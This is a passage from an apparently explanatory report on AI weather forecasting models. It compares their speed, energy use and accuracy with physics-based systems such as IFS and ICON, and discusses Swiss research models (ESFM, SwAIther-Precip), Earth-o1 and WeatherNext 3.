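ECMWF's main physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), takes steps of seven and a half minutes at its 9-kilometre resolution, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. The ICON simulations with ten-second steps would need 86,400. The steps have to be short because the equations give the weather's current rate of change, which soon goes out of date. If the steps are too long, the calculation can become unstable and produce nonsense. A neural network trained on pairs of weather states six hours apart avoids this problem by estimating the whole six-hour change directly.

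The network also computes a much simpler atmosphere. IFS has 137 layers with about 6.6 million points each and takes 1,920 steps, which comes to roughly 1.7 trillion box updates. Aurora on the quarter-degree grid has 13 layers and takes 40 steps, which comes to about 540 million updates, over 3,000 times fewer. The network does a lot of arithmetic for each update, but most of it is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do extremely quickly.

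The table compares published run times. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) collects the developers' figures for the first three models and for GenCast. The other figures come from *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), which measured two AI models on the same chip and cites ECMWF's figure for IFS.

| Model | Forecast | Hardware | Time |
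|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model (2022), on a coarser grid | 10 days | 1 Nvidia A100 chip | 1.6 seconds |
| Pangu-Weather, from Huawei | 10 days | 1 Nvidia V100 chip | 14 seconds |
| GraphCast, from Google DeepMind | 10 days | 1 Google TPU v4 chip | Under 1 minute |
| GraphCast, measured again in 2026 | 15 days | 1 Nvidia H200 chip | 4 minutes 7 seconds |
| FCN3, from Nvidia | 15 days | 1 Nvidia H200 chip | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
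| GenCast, from Google DeepMind | 15 days, one ensemble member | 1 Google TPU v5 chip | About 8 minutes |
| IFS, high-resolution forecast | 10 days | 128 supercomputer nodes | About 30 minutes |

Start-up time probably explains most of the apparent discrepancy between the two GraphCast times. In the Norwegian tests, a three-day forecast took 151 seconds and a 15-day forecast took 247. The 48 extra jumps therefore took 96 seconds, or two seconds each, which leaves more than two minutes that don't depend on the length of the forecast. Loading the model presumably takes up most of that. At two seconds each, the jumps for a ten-day forecast take 80 seconds, so a weather service that kept the model loaded could avoid most of the wait.

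Knutti's figure of "a minute or so", quoted by eNCA, is therefore fair. His claim that the traditional method needs "hours" is less accurate, at least for the forecast calculation itself, which takes IFS half an hour, or only 30 times as long. But IFS uses 128 nodes for that half-hour, or 3,840 node-minutes, while the AI model uses one chip. That probably explains why he also spoke of models a thousand times faster.

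Developers report even larger speedups, which are harder to interpret. Microsoft says Aurora is roughly 5,000 times as fast as IFS. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* reports that Pangu-Weather is more than 10,000 times as fast as IFS, and that IFS needs several hours on hundreds of nodes. Pangu-Weather takes 1.4 seconds per forecast day, and four hours is about 10,000 times as long, so its developers may have compared one day of their forecast with a complete IFS run.

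### The costs of running and training

A minute on one of Alps's processors costs about one centime and uses about 0.02 kilowatt-hours, roughly enough to boil a cup of water. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), which tested AI forecasts on Alps, gives a discounted academic price of 2.88 Swiss francs and an energy use of about 4.8 kilowatt-hours per node-hour. Each node has four processors.

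ETH's announcement, as carried by ProClim, also listed lower energy use as an advantage of AI models. This is almost certainly right for a single forecast, but the size of the saving is uncertain. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* reports that there are no published measurements of the energy used by forecasts from any operational weather system, AI or physics-based. If each of the 128 nodes running IFS draws 700 watts (an assumption), a ten-day forecast uses about 45 kilowatt-hours, which is about 2,000 times as much as the one-minute AI run on Alps, though the IFS forecast is also far more detailed.

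Training also uses energy, which reduces the saving. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* estimates that training took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours for GraphCast and 62,000 for Pangu-Weather. Spread over a year of four forecasts a day, this adds 2 kilowatt-hours to each GraphCast forecast and 42 to each Pangu-Weather forecast. On these rough figures, a weather service that trained Pangu-Weather and replaced it after a year of such use would save hardly any energy. The saving becomes large if many services use the same model, or if one service runs it 50 times for every starting time.

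A weather service might also use the energy it saves to run more forecasts instead of lowering its electricity bill, as *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) points out. The paper also reports that training FourCastNet, an early AI model from 2022, used about as much energy as one ten-day physics-based forecast with 50 ensemble members.

Knutti called the models "expensive to train", which is true of some. FCN3's three training stages took nearly 90,000 chip-hours in total. On Alps, that would cost about 65,000 francs at the academic price, and the whole machine could finish in a little over eight hours if the work divided perfectly among its chips. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* reports about 100 chip-hours for Aardvark Weather, which would cost 72 francs at the same price. These figures cover only the final training. Developers usually try many versions first and seldom include the failed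 ones in their papers.

### Why the best average forecast is blurred

During training, software adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the average error. For one weather variable, a common form is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here L is the error to reduce, N is the number of grid points, and Σᵢ means adding up over every grid point i. The forecast at point i is fᵢ, and the reanalysis value there is xᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the cosine of the point's latitude, divided by the average cosine over the grid. The weights are needed because grid points get closer together towards the poles. Quarter-degree points are 28 kilometres apart along the equator but only 14 along the 60th parallel, so a point there represents half as much area and gets half the weight. To combine variables, developers first scale each one by how much it normally varies. Otherwise errors in pressure, which has values around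 100,000 pascals, would far outweigh errors in humidity.

This objective works well when the weather is predictable, but otherwise it gives the best score to a forecast that can't come true. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and the other will stay calm. A forecast that puts the storm in the first town has no error if it is right. If it is wrong, it is wrong in both towns, and the squared errors add up to 30² + 30² = 1,800, so its average squared error is 900. A forecast of 15 metres per second in both towns always has a squared error of 15² + 15² = 450. The network therefore does best by predicting 15 metres per second in both towns, although neither will have those winds. A forecast of no storm at all has a squared error of 30² = 900, the same as the average for the forecast that picks one town.

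The forecast with the least squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. Aurora's developers used absolute error instead, which the median minimizes. The median can be a worse forecast than the average. For example, if a storm is equally likely to hit any one of three towns, each town will probably stay calm, so the median forecast contains no storm.

Physics-based forecasts show how much squared error can fall when a forecast is blurred. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) lists errors for both a single IFS forecast and the average of the IFS ensemble. One day ahead, the average's error in temperature near the ground is 5 percent smaller. Ten days ahead, when the ensemble members disagree much more, it is 21 percent smaller (2.13 degrees against 2.69). Both use essentially the same physics, so nearly all of the improvement comes from smoothing. An AI model can also lower its error by smoothing,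 so a lower average error at long lead times is weak evidence that it forecasts storms better.

### Ensembles and how to score them

In an ensemble, half of the forecasts would show the whole storm in the first town and half would show it in the second, so a forecaster could estimate a 50 percent chance for each.

An AI model can produce different ensemble members in several ways. Forecasters can change the starting state slightly, as they do with physics-based models. Developers can also train the network with random numbers as an extra input, so that every run differs. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* instead makes small random changes to the adjustable values of a finished model, which requires no further training. GenCast starts each step from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible weather map, which is why one member takes eight minutes. Furner, Hahner and colleagues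 report in *Building a data-driven Earth system model at ECMWF* that ECMWF runs both a single forecast and an ensemble with its own AI system, AIFS.

Scoring an ensemble requires a measure that rewards an honest spread. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two members picked independently and at random from the ensemble, y is what actually happened, and E means the average over all picks. The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, so that spread doesn't count against the ensemble when the outcome is uncertain. Lower scores are better. If all members are identical, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

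The table gives the scores for the first of the two towns.

| Members' winds in metres per second | Score if the storm comes | Score if it stays calm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| All 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Half 30, half 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Half 60, half 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

For the third row, if the storm comes, half the members are exactly right and half are off by 30, so the first term is 15. Two members picked at random differ by 30 half of the time, so the average distance between them is 15, and half of that is 7.5. The score is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. This ensemble beats the confident forecast, the blurred one and the one that exaggerates the storm, so training on this score pushes a network to keep its storms at full strength.

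But the score is calculated separately for each place. An ensemble in which half the members predict a storm in both towns and the other half predict none would get the same 7.5 in each town, even though two storms are impossible. Some developers therefore add a second term that compares patterns across the whole map.

*Sonny-ENS* trained an AI ensemble with CRPS on only two graphics chips. With 51 members, the ensemble scored 32 percent better than the IFS ensemble on temperature near the ground one day ahead, 16 percent better five days ahead and 7 percent better ten days ahead. Its lead was smaller for wind near the ground, falling from 7 percent one day ahead to about 1 percent ten days ahead. These are averages over all kinds of weather, so they don't measure how well AI models forecast dangerous weather.

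An ensemble also takes more computing time, but its members can run in parallel because they don't depend on each other. If each forecast takes one minute, 51 members take 51 minutes on one chip or one minute on 51 chips, which is less than half a percent of the chips in the Alps supercomputer.

### What the minute leaves out

Most AI models can start their one-minute forecast only after a weather centre has collected the latest observations and run data assimilation on a supercomputer. A service that replaced IFS with Aurora would save the half-hour IFS spends on the forecast itself, but would still need the expensive system that prepares the starting data.

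Data assimilation also limits what an AI model can learn. Weather centres thin out or discard more than 90 percent of the available satellite information to keep the calculation manageable, according to *Earth-o1* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on ERA5 learns only from what remains.

Aardvark Weather was an early attempt to avoid the first of these problems. One network converts observations into a gridded state, a second steps that state forward in time, and a set of small networks converts the result into local forecasts. Aardvark doesn't need conventional data assimilation when it runs, but its developers first trained the second network on ERA5, so that network still learned from a reanalysis.

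### Forecasting directly from observations

Earth-o1, which Gong and colleagues developed mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, learns how the atmosphere changes directly from measurements. Its petabyte-scale training data came from ten instruments on polar-orbiting satellites, three geostationary satellite sources and seven networks that take direct measurements, including weather stations, balloons and aircraft. The satellite data were Level 1, which means nobody had yet converted the signals into estimates of rainfall or temperature.

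The main difficulty is gaps in the data. A polar-orbiting satellite covers only about 5 percent of the globe at any moment, and two instruments rarely measure the same place at the same time. During training, software hides some of the measurements within a 12-hour window, and the network has to reconstruct them from the rest. To work out a hidden microwave signal from an infrared image and a few ground stations, the network must learn how these measurements are related. It stores the combined result as a kind of compressed description of the atmosphere.

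A second network takes that description for one period and predicts it for the next, much as Aurora does with its patches. The output is a forecast of what the satellites and weather stations will measure. Other networks can then convert the predicted measurements into quantities such as rainfall, sea ice or carbon monoxide. Earth-o1 doesn't need a separate estimate of the present state, so it could in principle begin forecasting as soon as the observations arrive.

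In tests on past weather, Gong and colleagues found that Earth-o1's surface forecasts were about as accurate as those of IFS. For one component of the wind, the two had the same average error over the first 18 hours. Earth-o1 then did slightly better up to four days ahead (an average error of about 2.4 against 2.6), and also at eight to ten days. This is impressive for a model with no equations and no reanalysis in its training data. However, its long-range lead may be partly due to blurring, since the forecasting network was trained on squared error and Earth-o1 doesn't yet produce ensembles.

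The rainfall test, which covered 20 days in July 2023, is weaker. Earth-o1 missed fewer cases of the heaviest rain than IFS during the first ten hours and about as many afterwards. Gong and colleagues checked the forecasts against rainfall data from ATMS, a satellite instrument whose data Earth-o1 also uses, so the comparison may have favoured Earth-o1. The number of misses also means little without the number of false alarms, because a model that predicted heavy rain everywhere would miss nothing.

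Earth-o1 also estimated the present weather well. Its temperatures at weather stations were off by 1.17 degrees on average, matching or beating ERA5. Part of that advantage arises because ERA5 gives one value for an area about 30 kilometres across, and a station on a mountainside can be much colder than the valley below. But such local differences are important in a country like Switzerland.

A model like Earth-o1, which learns from observations, trains mainly on a satellite archive. It can use raw infrared readings directly, and it benefits from long periods when several instruments were working at once, because it has to learn how their signals are related. A model that trains on ERA5 needs at most about 5 petabytes of data, and usually much less, because it uses only a selection of variables and levels. Its design would have to change before it could train on another decade of raw infrared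 readings.

Gong and colleagues used between 50,000 and 200,000 samples to train the part of Earth-o1 that combines observations. The reconstruction error, which is the error in filling in hidden measurements, was proportional to D^(−0.144), where D is the number of samples. Doubling the data reduced this error by about 10 percent, whereas doubling the size of the network reduced it by less than 4 percent. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 120 times as much data, but it may not continue that far, since the experiment covered only a fourfold range. The experiment also didn't test forecasting.

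This is the best argument so far that the Lugano archive could improve weather forecasts, but it applies to only part of the archive. Radar images of the ground and laser measurements of ice sheets would add little to a model of this kind. NASA has relevant data, including more than 20 years of infrared readings from AIRS, an instrument on its Aqua satellite. Earth-o1 also uses AIRS data, but many of the other instruments in its training data fly on weather satellites that belong to NOAA, the US military, Europe or Japan. The 40 petabytes still to come from NOAA might therefore be more useful for a Swiss version of Earth-o1 than most of the 100 petabytes from NASA.

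## What have Swiss AI weather models achieved so far?

Swiss researchers have built two research systems: the Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM), a general model of weather and climate, and SwAIther-Precip, a tool that sharpens rain forecasts over Switzerland. ESFM appeared in April 2026, three months before ETH announced the copy of NASA data, but it was trained partly on NASA's MODIS imagery, so it is the closest available preview of what the copy might produce. Its main strength is handling missing data. Its ordinary forecasts are competitive at short lead times but weaker at longer ones.

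ESFM comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme in which ETH, EPFL and partners develop foundation models using Alps. The initiative's weather project is called Weather and Climate Foundation Models, according to EPFL's *New AI closes data gaps and shows how extreme weather emerges* (2026). Torsten Hoefler, one of ESFM's developers, is also chief AI architect at CSCS, which holds the NASA files.

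Anyone may download, change and reuse the model. Swiss AI's *ESFM*, the project's code repository, contains the training programs and links to the finished models. Many of the programs read data from specific folders at CSCS, so outsiders will need to adapt them.

### What ESFM adds to Aurora

ESFM keeps the main part of Aurora, which computes how the weather changes over six hours, and rebuilds much of what comes before it. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2025) describes how Aurora's encoder stacks the weather variables like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph, then converts each patch of the stack into a token, a list of 512 numbers. It does this separately for the surface and each level of the atmosphere. Each token mixes variables such as temperature and wind, so it is awkward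 to leave one out or add another.

ESFM gives each variable its own token. *Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM)* (Ozdemir, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lets researchers shuffle different sets of variables during training and extend the model to new tasks more easily. For example, a researcher can add an encoder for soil moisture data without rebuilding the one for wind.

With separate tokens for each variable, the network still has to learn that humidity depends on temperature. ESFM does this with axial attention. Attention is a calculation that updates each token using information from the others, giving some more weight than others. "Axial" means that it runs along one axis of the data at a time, here the list of variables. The temperature token for a patch over Bern is combined with the humidity and pressure tokens for the same patch, and a later part of the network combines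 information from Bern and neighbouring patches.

With 69 maps of 65,000 patches each, as in Aurora, comparing every token with every other would require about 20 trillion comparisons, while comparing only the 69 tokens within each patch requires about 310 million.

The developers also wanted ESFM to accept data that don't come as complete maps. Ozdemir, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ESFM*, a conference summary, that the model groups grids of similar resolution and uses different encoders for grids with very different resolutions. Weather stations have their own encoders, which treat each station as a single-pixel patch, so a temperature reading from Davos doesn't have to represent a square 28 kilometres across.

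Where a measurement is missing, ESFM inserts a special token whose numbers it learned during training. Entering zero would be risky because zero can be a real value. For rainfall, it would mean that no rain fell, not that there was no rain gauge. The developers also hide parts of the data during training so that the network learns to work with gaps.

### From a patchy image to a full map

If cloud covers most of West Africa when MODIS measures ground temperature, ESFM receives a grid with data in only a few places. An encoder for that variable and resolution turns the patches with measurements into tokens and puts the missing-data token everywhere else. The model also records the place and time of each measurement.

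In the sparsest satellite tests, only about 3 percent of pixels have values. If those pixels were scattered at random and ESFM used Aurora's four-by-four patches, 61 percent of patches would contain no measurements (0.97^16). Clouds leave gaps in clusters, so the real share would be higher.

ESFM then fills the empty patches using other information, which EPFL says can include temperature, humidity, soil type, topography and whether a place is land or sea. Axial attention brings in the other variables for the same place. The main network adds information from neighbouring places and the previous time step, moves everything forward in time, and passes it to the decoder, which produces a complete map, including the places that had no input data.

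This ability is useful, but the complete map is hard to check. MODIS can measure quantities such as ground temperature only under clear skies, so if it is the reference, the cloudy parts of the map go untested. The ground under a thick cloud is usually cooler by day than it would be in sunshine, so a model could do well in such a test and still overestimate daytime temperatures under every cloud. Independent thermometers on the ground could reveal the error.

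ESFM can use satellite records that have gaps, which makes it useful for the Lugano archive, where gaps are normal. A model that needs complete maps can use such records only after someone has filled the gaps, usually through data assimilation.

### How well does it forecast?

Ozdemir and colleagues tested ESFM on ERA5, ERA5 with whole regions hidden, climate simulations, sparse MODIS images and weather station data. They describe the results as "competitive or superior relative to state-of-the-art benchmarks". They also found that ESFM could predict variables in regions or at heights where it had no starting data, and that the predicted temperature, pressure and humidity were consistent with each other. A model that filled each gap separately might predict a temperature and a humidity that are each plausible but can't occur together.

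The case for ESFM is strongest in these tests with missing data, because most earlier models weren't designed for them. That also makes the comparison a little easy for ESFM. Aurora is designed for complete maps, so its poor performance without them is little evidence of how ESFM would compare with data assimilation, which weather centres have used to fill gaps for decades.

With complete data, the advantage is less clear. The developers' model card for an ensemble version of ESFM describes its results as competitive at short lead times. At longer lead times, the ensembles that weather centres already run perform better.

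Part of the gap probably comes from how this version steps forward in time. It makes eight forecasts for six hours ahead, averages them, and starts the next step from the average. Averaging blurs any storm whose position is uncertain. A conventional ensemble runs each member forward from its own forecast, which takes more computation but keeps the possible storm positions separate.

The eight forecasts in the ensemble share a single pass through the main network. The model then scales and shifts the results differently for each forecast, a technique called adaptive layer normalisation. This keeps the ensemble's computation low because the most demanding part runs once instead of eight times.

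Its training uses a version of the CRPS, the ensemble score, that corrects for small ensembles. The ordinary score compares each member with every member, including itself, so it underestimates a small ensemble's spread. For example, if four members predict winds of 30 metres per second and four predict none, the average difference is 15 metres per second, or 17.1 without the self-comparisons. The developers use a formula close to the one without self-comparisons and add the error of the ensemble's average.

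Eight members are also too few to capture rare dangers reliably. If a flood-producing storm has a 5 percent chance and each member is an independent draw, there is a 66 percent chance that none of the eight will show it. With 51 members, that chance falls to 7 percent. The model card warns against assuming that eight members cover extreme outcomes, and against using any version of ESFM as the sole basis for safety decisions.

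It also includes a warning that the ensemble version needs complete input and is not meant for sparse or missing data, which readers of the publicity would not expect. ESFM is a family of models with a common design, trained for different experiments. One can work from a patchy satellite image and another can estimate uncertainty, but a flood forecaster in a country with few weather stations would want both abilities in one model.

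### A typhoon and the polar stratosphere

ESFM's developers tested the model on Doksuri, a tropical storm that grew rapidly into a super typhoon in July 2023 and caused severe damage in the Philippines and China. EPFL reports that ESFM predicted the wind strength "with remarkable accuracy over several days" and gave a realistic picture of the storm's position, speed and growth. EPFL does not give any wind speeds or say how far off the predicted track was.

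Doksuri was not in the training data, which counts in ESFM's favour. The ensemble version builds on an ERA5 forecasting model that, according to the model card, was trained on data from 1979 to 2020, so that model can't have memorised the storm.

Still, Doksuri is only one storm, and the developers chose it after it had happened. The western Pacific has around 25 named storms in a typical year. Running ESFM on all of them would show whether Doksuri was a lucky case and how often the model predicts a super typhoon when only an ordinary storm occurs. The reference data, ERA5, also usually understates a typhoon's strongest winds because its grid is too coarse for the core, so a forecast could agree closely with ERA5 and still underestimate the winds that people in the storm's path would face.

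The other case study concerns sudden stratospheric warmings in 2024. In these events, the ring of strong winds high above the winter pole breaks down, and the air there can warm by tens of degrees within days. The disturbance sometimes affects the weather below for weeks, such as by making cold spells in Europe more likely. Ozdemir and colleagues report accurate estimates of the position and strength of both the typhoon and the warmings.

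This is a different test from a typhoon because the pattern is thousands of kilometres wide, so a coarse grid can represent it well. But the model has few examples to learn from. About six major northern warmings occur per decade, so a 42-year training period contains roughly 25. Success with the 2024 events suggests that ESFM has learned something from those examples, but it doesn't show how early the model can predict a warming or how many it would wrongly predict in a quiet winter.

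### A live test

A Swiss team has also entered ESFM in AI Weather Quest, an ECMWF contest to forecast temperature, pressure and rain about three and four weeks ahead. The test is demanding because teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known. According to ECMWF's page for the team, *SwissAIClimate*, the team uses ESFM to make eight forecasts from each of the 12 latest available states of the atmosphere, for a total of 96. Each forecast runs for 150 steps, or 37.5 days.

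The forecasts have little practical value unless they beat climatology, the usual weather for the time of year, which is harder than it sounds at this range. In *Subseasonal-to-Seasonal strategies for the Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM)*, a poster covering December 2025 to February 2026, Wilczyński, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) call ESFM's performance "stable and reasonable" against the other AI models. That may be fair, but the Swiss team is not among the seven that beat climatology that winter. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* lists those seven, led by a group from Microsoft, Harvard and other institutions.

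The result is limited evidence about ESFM's new features, because the version that the team described to ECMWF didn't use the new ways of encoding variables. That version had 1.3 billion adjustable values and started from Microsoft's finished Aurora model, which the team trained further on ERA5 alone and only on single steps. Its ensemble spread too widely, with some members drifting into unusually high or low values.

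The developers are considering several fixes, including training the model on longer sequences. They may also have it use older data for things that change slowly, such as sea temperature, and only recent data for wind. Wilczyński and colleagues report that small add-on networks, trained for successive steps, improved the longer forecasts with little extra computation.

To simulate much longer periods, a model must first remain stable. Lehmann, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Extending foundation models from weather to climate*, found that both Aurora and ESFM stayed stable for more than 35 years, or over 51,000 six-hour steps. They checked for smoothing, visual artefacts, slow drift and loss of the seasons. This stability makes ESFM a candidate for climate research, but its simulated climate could still be wrong, since a stable model could repeat a plausible year forever and miss global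 warming. The developers therefore also trained ESFM on simulations from eight climate models and added climate forcings, the outside influences that push the climate in one direction.

### Can it learn about water?

Floods and droughts depend on what happens to rain after it lands, which most AI weather models leave out. Before releasing ESFM, members of its team tested whether Aurora already contained useful information about water on land. Lehmann and colleagues froze Aurora so that training couldn't change it, then attached a decoder for each new quantity. Each decoder has about 300,000 adjustable values, a tiny fraction of Aurora's. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all of Aurora with the new quantities as both input and output.

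The table gives the results for forecasts six hours ahead in 2020. A correlation of 1 means the predicted map has exactly the same pattern as ERA5's map, and a correlation of 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

| Quantity | Correlation, small decoder | Correlation, whole model fine-tuned | Average error, small decoder | Average error, whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.040 mm | 0.019 mm |
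| Soil moisture, top metre | 0.969 | 0.999 | 15 mm | 1 mm |
| Runoff | 0.420 | 0.559 | 0.005 mm | 0.003 mm |

The small decoders needed half the training time and 35 percent less memory, which would make them attractive to groups without a supercomputer. They did well on evaporation, which depends closely on heat, wind and humidity. Lehmann and colleagues take this as evidence that Aurora has learned real physical relationships.

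The soil moisture scores overstate the skill of both methods. The Sahara is dry and the Congo basin is wet in almost any week, so even a map of typical soil moisture would have a high correlation. The fine-tuned model also received the current soil moisture as input, and soil moisture changes little in six hours, so the model could score close to 0.999 by copying that input.

The results were worst for runoff, the water that drains off or through the soil towards rivers, which is the quantity that matters most for floods. The small decoder's correlation of 0.42 accounts for only 18 percent of the variation in runoff, and its average error was about two thirds of the average runoff. Full fine-tuning raises the share of variation accounted for to 31 percent. Runoff is hard to predict because it comes in bursts and depends on details such as slope and how wet the soil already was, most of which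 Aurora was never given. ESFM's design should make these details easier to supply. EPFL says the new model links air, land and water more precisely than earlier AI models do, and that it might help predict droughts.

### How much computing did it take?

Training the ensemble version took 20 hours on 16 of Alps's processors, which costs about 230 Swiss francs at the academic price used for AI forecasts on Alps. The network is small, with about 115 million adjustable values, and the figure covers only the last stage, in which the developers turned a finished forecasting model into an ensemble. The contest version used 32 processors and started from Aurora, which Microsoft had already trained. The earlier stages must have cost far more, but these two examples suggest that an open foundation model is worth having because a small group can afford to adapt it once somebody has paid for the main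 training.

The team is also exploring a design in which different parts of the network specialise in different regions or types of weather. *ESFM-MoE* (Cheng, Özdemir and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to build a larger model without running all of it every time, but reports no results yet.

### Sharper rain forecasts for Switzerland

ESFM's forecasts, like those of other global AI models, are limited in a country like Switzerland because the grid squares are wider than many valleys. At that latitude, a quarter-degree square measures about 28 by 19 kilometres and can contain a lake, a town and a 3,000-metre peak. Fewer than 80 squares cover the whole country.

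*SwAIther-Precip* (Assouline, Koch and colleagues, 2026) turns finished forecasts from AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, into rain maps on a 1-kilometre grid, for lead times from six hours to six days. It splits the job into two steps because AIFS has errors that change with lead time, and adding fine detail would not correct them. AIFS may put rain in the wrong place, spread it over too large an area or get the amount wrong.

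The first step therefore corrects the coarse forecast:

corrected rain = p + g × U(x)

Here x is the AIFS forecast, including wind, humidity and terrain, after the software has scaled and shifted it by amounts that depend on the lead time, and p is the rain part of x. The network U outputs a correction at each point, and a single number, g, sets how much of it to apply. Since g starts at zero, training begins close to the original forecast and departs from it only where that reduces the error.

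In the second step, another network adds the detail. The developers took Swiss rain maps that combine radar and rain-gauge data, blurred them to AIFS's resolution, and trained the network to restore the originals from the blurred maps and the terrain. The network starts from random noise, as GenCast does, so it can produce many different detailed maps from the same coarse one.

Forecasts that were corrected and then sharpened had a CRPS 48 percent lower than that of AIFS forecasts that were only sharpened. At six days, one model trained on all lead times did 13 percent better than models trained for a single lead time. At three days, the two-step method was also clearly more accurate on most measures than a single network that did both steps at once. These results support correcting first and sharpening afterwards.

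The forecast uses a 1-kilometre grid, but Assouline and colleagues put its effective resolution at about 4 kilometres for lead times up to five days. This means that rainfall patterns larger than about 4 kilometres vary about as much in the forecast as they do in reality. The forecast can still place realistic showers in the wrong valley.

The method does worst with patterns between 20 and 100 kilometres across, about the size of many thunderstorm clusters. The corrected forecasts vary too little at this scale because the first step gives a single, blurred answer. The second step can't restore a band of rain that the first has smoothed away.

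A related weakness is that all the ensemble's members start from the same AIFS forecast and the same correction, so they differ in the details of the rain but hardly at all in the larger weather pattern. If AIFS predicts that a storm will hit Austria and it hits Ticino instead, every member will be wrong. Starting from an AI ensemble would help, but Assouline and colleagues chose a single forecast to limit the computation needed.

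### What MeteoSwiss uses every day

The 48 percent improvement is over AIFS, which is much less detailed than the model MeteoSwiss already uses. Since May 2024, MeteoSwiss has made its regional forecasts with ICON, a physics-based model that it runs on the Alps supercomputer in two versions. One has a grid of about 1 kilometre and produces 11 forecasts every three hours, most of them for the next 33 hours. The other has a grid of 2.1 kilometres and produces 21 forecasts every six hours, for the next five days. Together they produce 172 forecasts a day.

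SwAIther-Precip therefore forecasts only one day further ahead than ICON. Its main attraction is that it takes little computing power to run, and perhaps that it could add many more ensemble members. To be worth using in the daily forecast, it would have to beat ICON on Swiss rain or improve the forecast when forecasters use both. That is harder than beating a global model with 28-kilometre grid squares.

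ECMWF already runs an AI forecasting model, AIFS, operationally. Switzerland is a member state, so MeteoSwiss can consult AIFS alongside the European physics-based forecasts. ESFM is further from operational use. Its developers told ECMWF that they hadn't designed it specifically for real-time forecasting, and EPFL quotes Sebastian Schemm, an atmospheric scientist on the team, as saying that it is neither a classical climate model nor a weather forecasting model. He sees it as a base for other tools.

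MeteoSwiss does have a way to bring such tools into service. MeteoSwiss (2024) announced a partnership in which it develops AI methods with the Swiss Data Science Center, using computers at CSCS, and then operates them. The plans include automatic use of weather cameras, quality control of measurements and more detailed climate data. Daniele Nerini, a MeteoSwiss scientist, is one of SwAIther-Precip's developers, which should at least make MeteoSwiss more likely to consider it.

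MeteoSwiss and ETH are also helping to build a larger European model, WeatherGenerator. ECMWF leads the project, which has 16 partners and EU funding, and AIwire (2025) lists floods and heatwaves among the model's intended uses. CSCS is contributing a service for moving large datasets efficiently, and it now faces much the same problem with the copy of NASA's data.

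## How well do AI models forecast extreme weather?

As of late 2026, the best AI models forecast ordinary weather and the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the best physics-based models do. AI models used to be poor at forecasting how strong an extreme event would become, but some 2026 models have largely overcome this, at least for hurricanes and heat. Their forecasts of very heavy rain remain mostly untested.

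### The leading models in late 2026

Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. The model makes 64 forecasts for the next 15 days and starts a new set every hour (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). Its grid spacing near the ground is 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres, the same as that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Most AI models start from an estimate of the weather, called an analysis, that is already 6 to 12 hours old when forecasters can use it. WeatherNext 3 also uses hourly images from geostationary satellites, which arrive within about an hour. At 14:00, for example, the latest analysis describes the weather at 06:00. The model starts from ECMWF's two-hour forecast for 08:00 and adds satellite images up to 13:00. For rain, the hourly updates add two to three hours of lead time, which could matter a lot in a fast-growing storm. But the model still depends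 on ECMWF's physics-based system for its starting point.

During training, Google compared WeatherNext 3's output with past measurements from roughly 20,000 land stations, as well as ships and buoys, so the network learned how a particular spot differs from the grid square around it. The model doesn't use the latest thermometer readings when it makes a forecast. Google trained the rain forecasts partly on NASA's IMERG maps and partly on its own rainfall dataset, which it derived from the radar on NASA's GPM satellite.

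The table shows how much WeatherNext 3 reduced the CRPS, the ensemble score. The AIFS row covers six weeks of live forecasts in July and August 2026, and the other rows cover 2024, which Google left out of the training data.

| Quantity | Compared with | Reduction in error score |
|---|---|---|
| Weather above the ground | WeatherNext 2 | About 5% |
| Weather above the ground | AIFS ensemble, version 2 | About 10% in the first week |
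| Temperature at weather stations | WeatherNext 2 | Up to 30% |
| Temperature at weather stations | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Up to 40% |
| Rain, checked against IMERG | WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Up to 60% |
| Rain, checked against US radar | The same two | Up to 30% |
| Rain, checked against rain gauges | The same two | Up to 10% |

The 5 percent gain over WeatherNext 2 amounts to about six hours of extra lead time. Google achieved this in a little over a year, whereas weather forecasting traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade.

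The rain scores depend heavily on which data the forecasts are checked against. Google trained the model on IMERG, so a good score against IMERG partly reflects how well the model learned to imitate that dataset. Rain gauges are a more independent check, but they measure rain at single points, which probably makes every global model look worse.

These rain scores don't cover downpours. Rasp and colleagues stopped at 4 millimetres in six hours because heavier falls were too rare to score reliably, and they left extreme rain for later work. WeatherNext 3's gains were largest around the boundary between rain and no rain. These results therefore don't show whether the model would help a flood forecaster.

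High mountains pose a similar problem. Early versions of the model had strong temperature biases in the Himalayas and Andes, where there are few stations. Google reduced the biases by adding artificial stations with values taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts. This is a sensible fix, but in much of the Himalayas the model was therefore trained on another model's temperature estimates.

### AI forecasts in daily use

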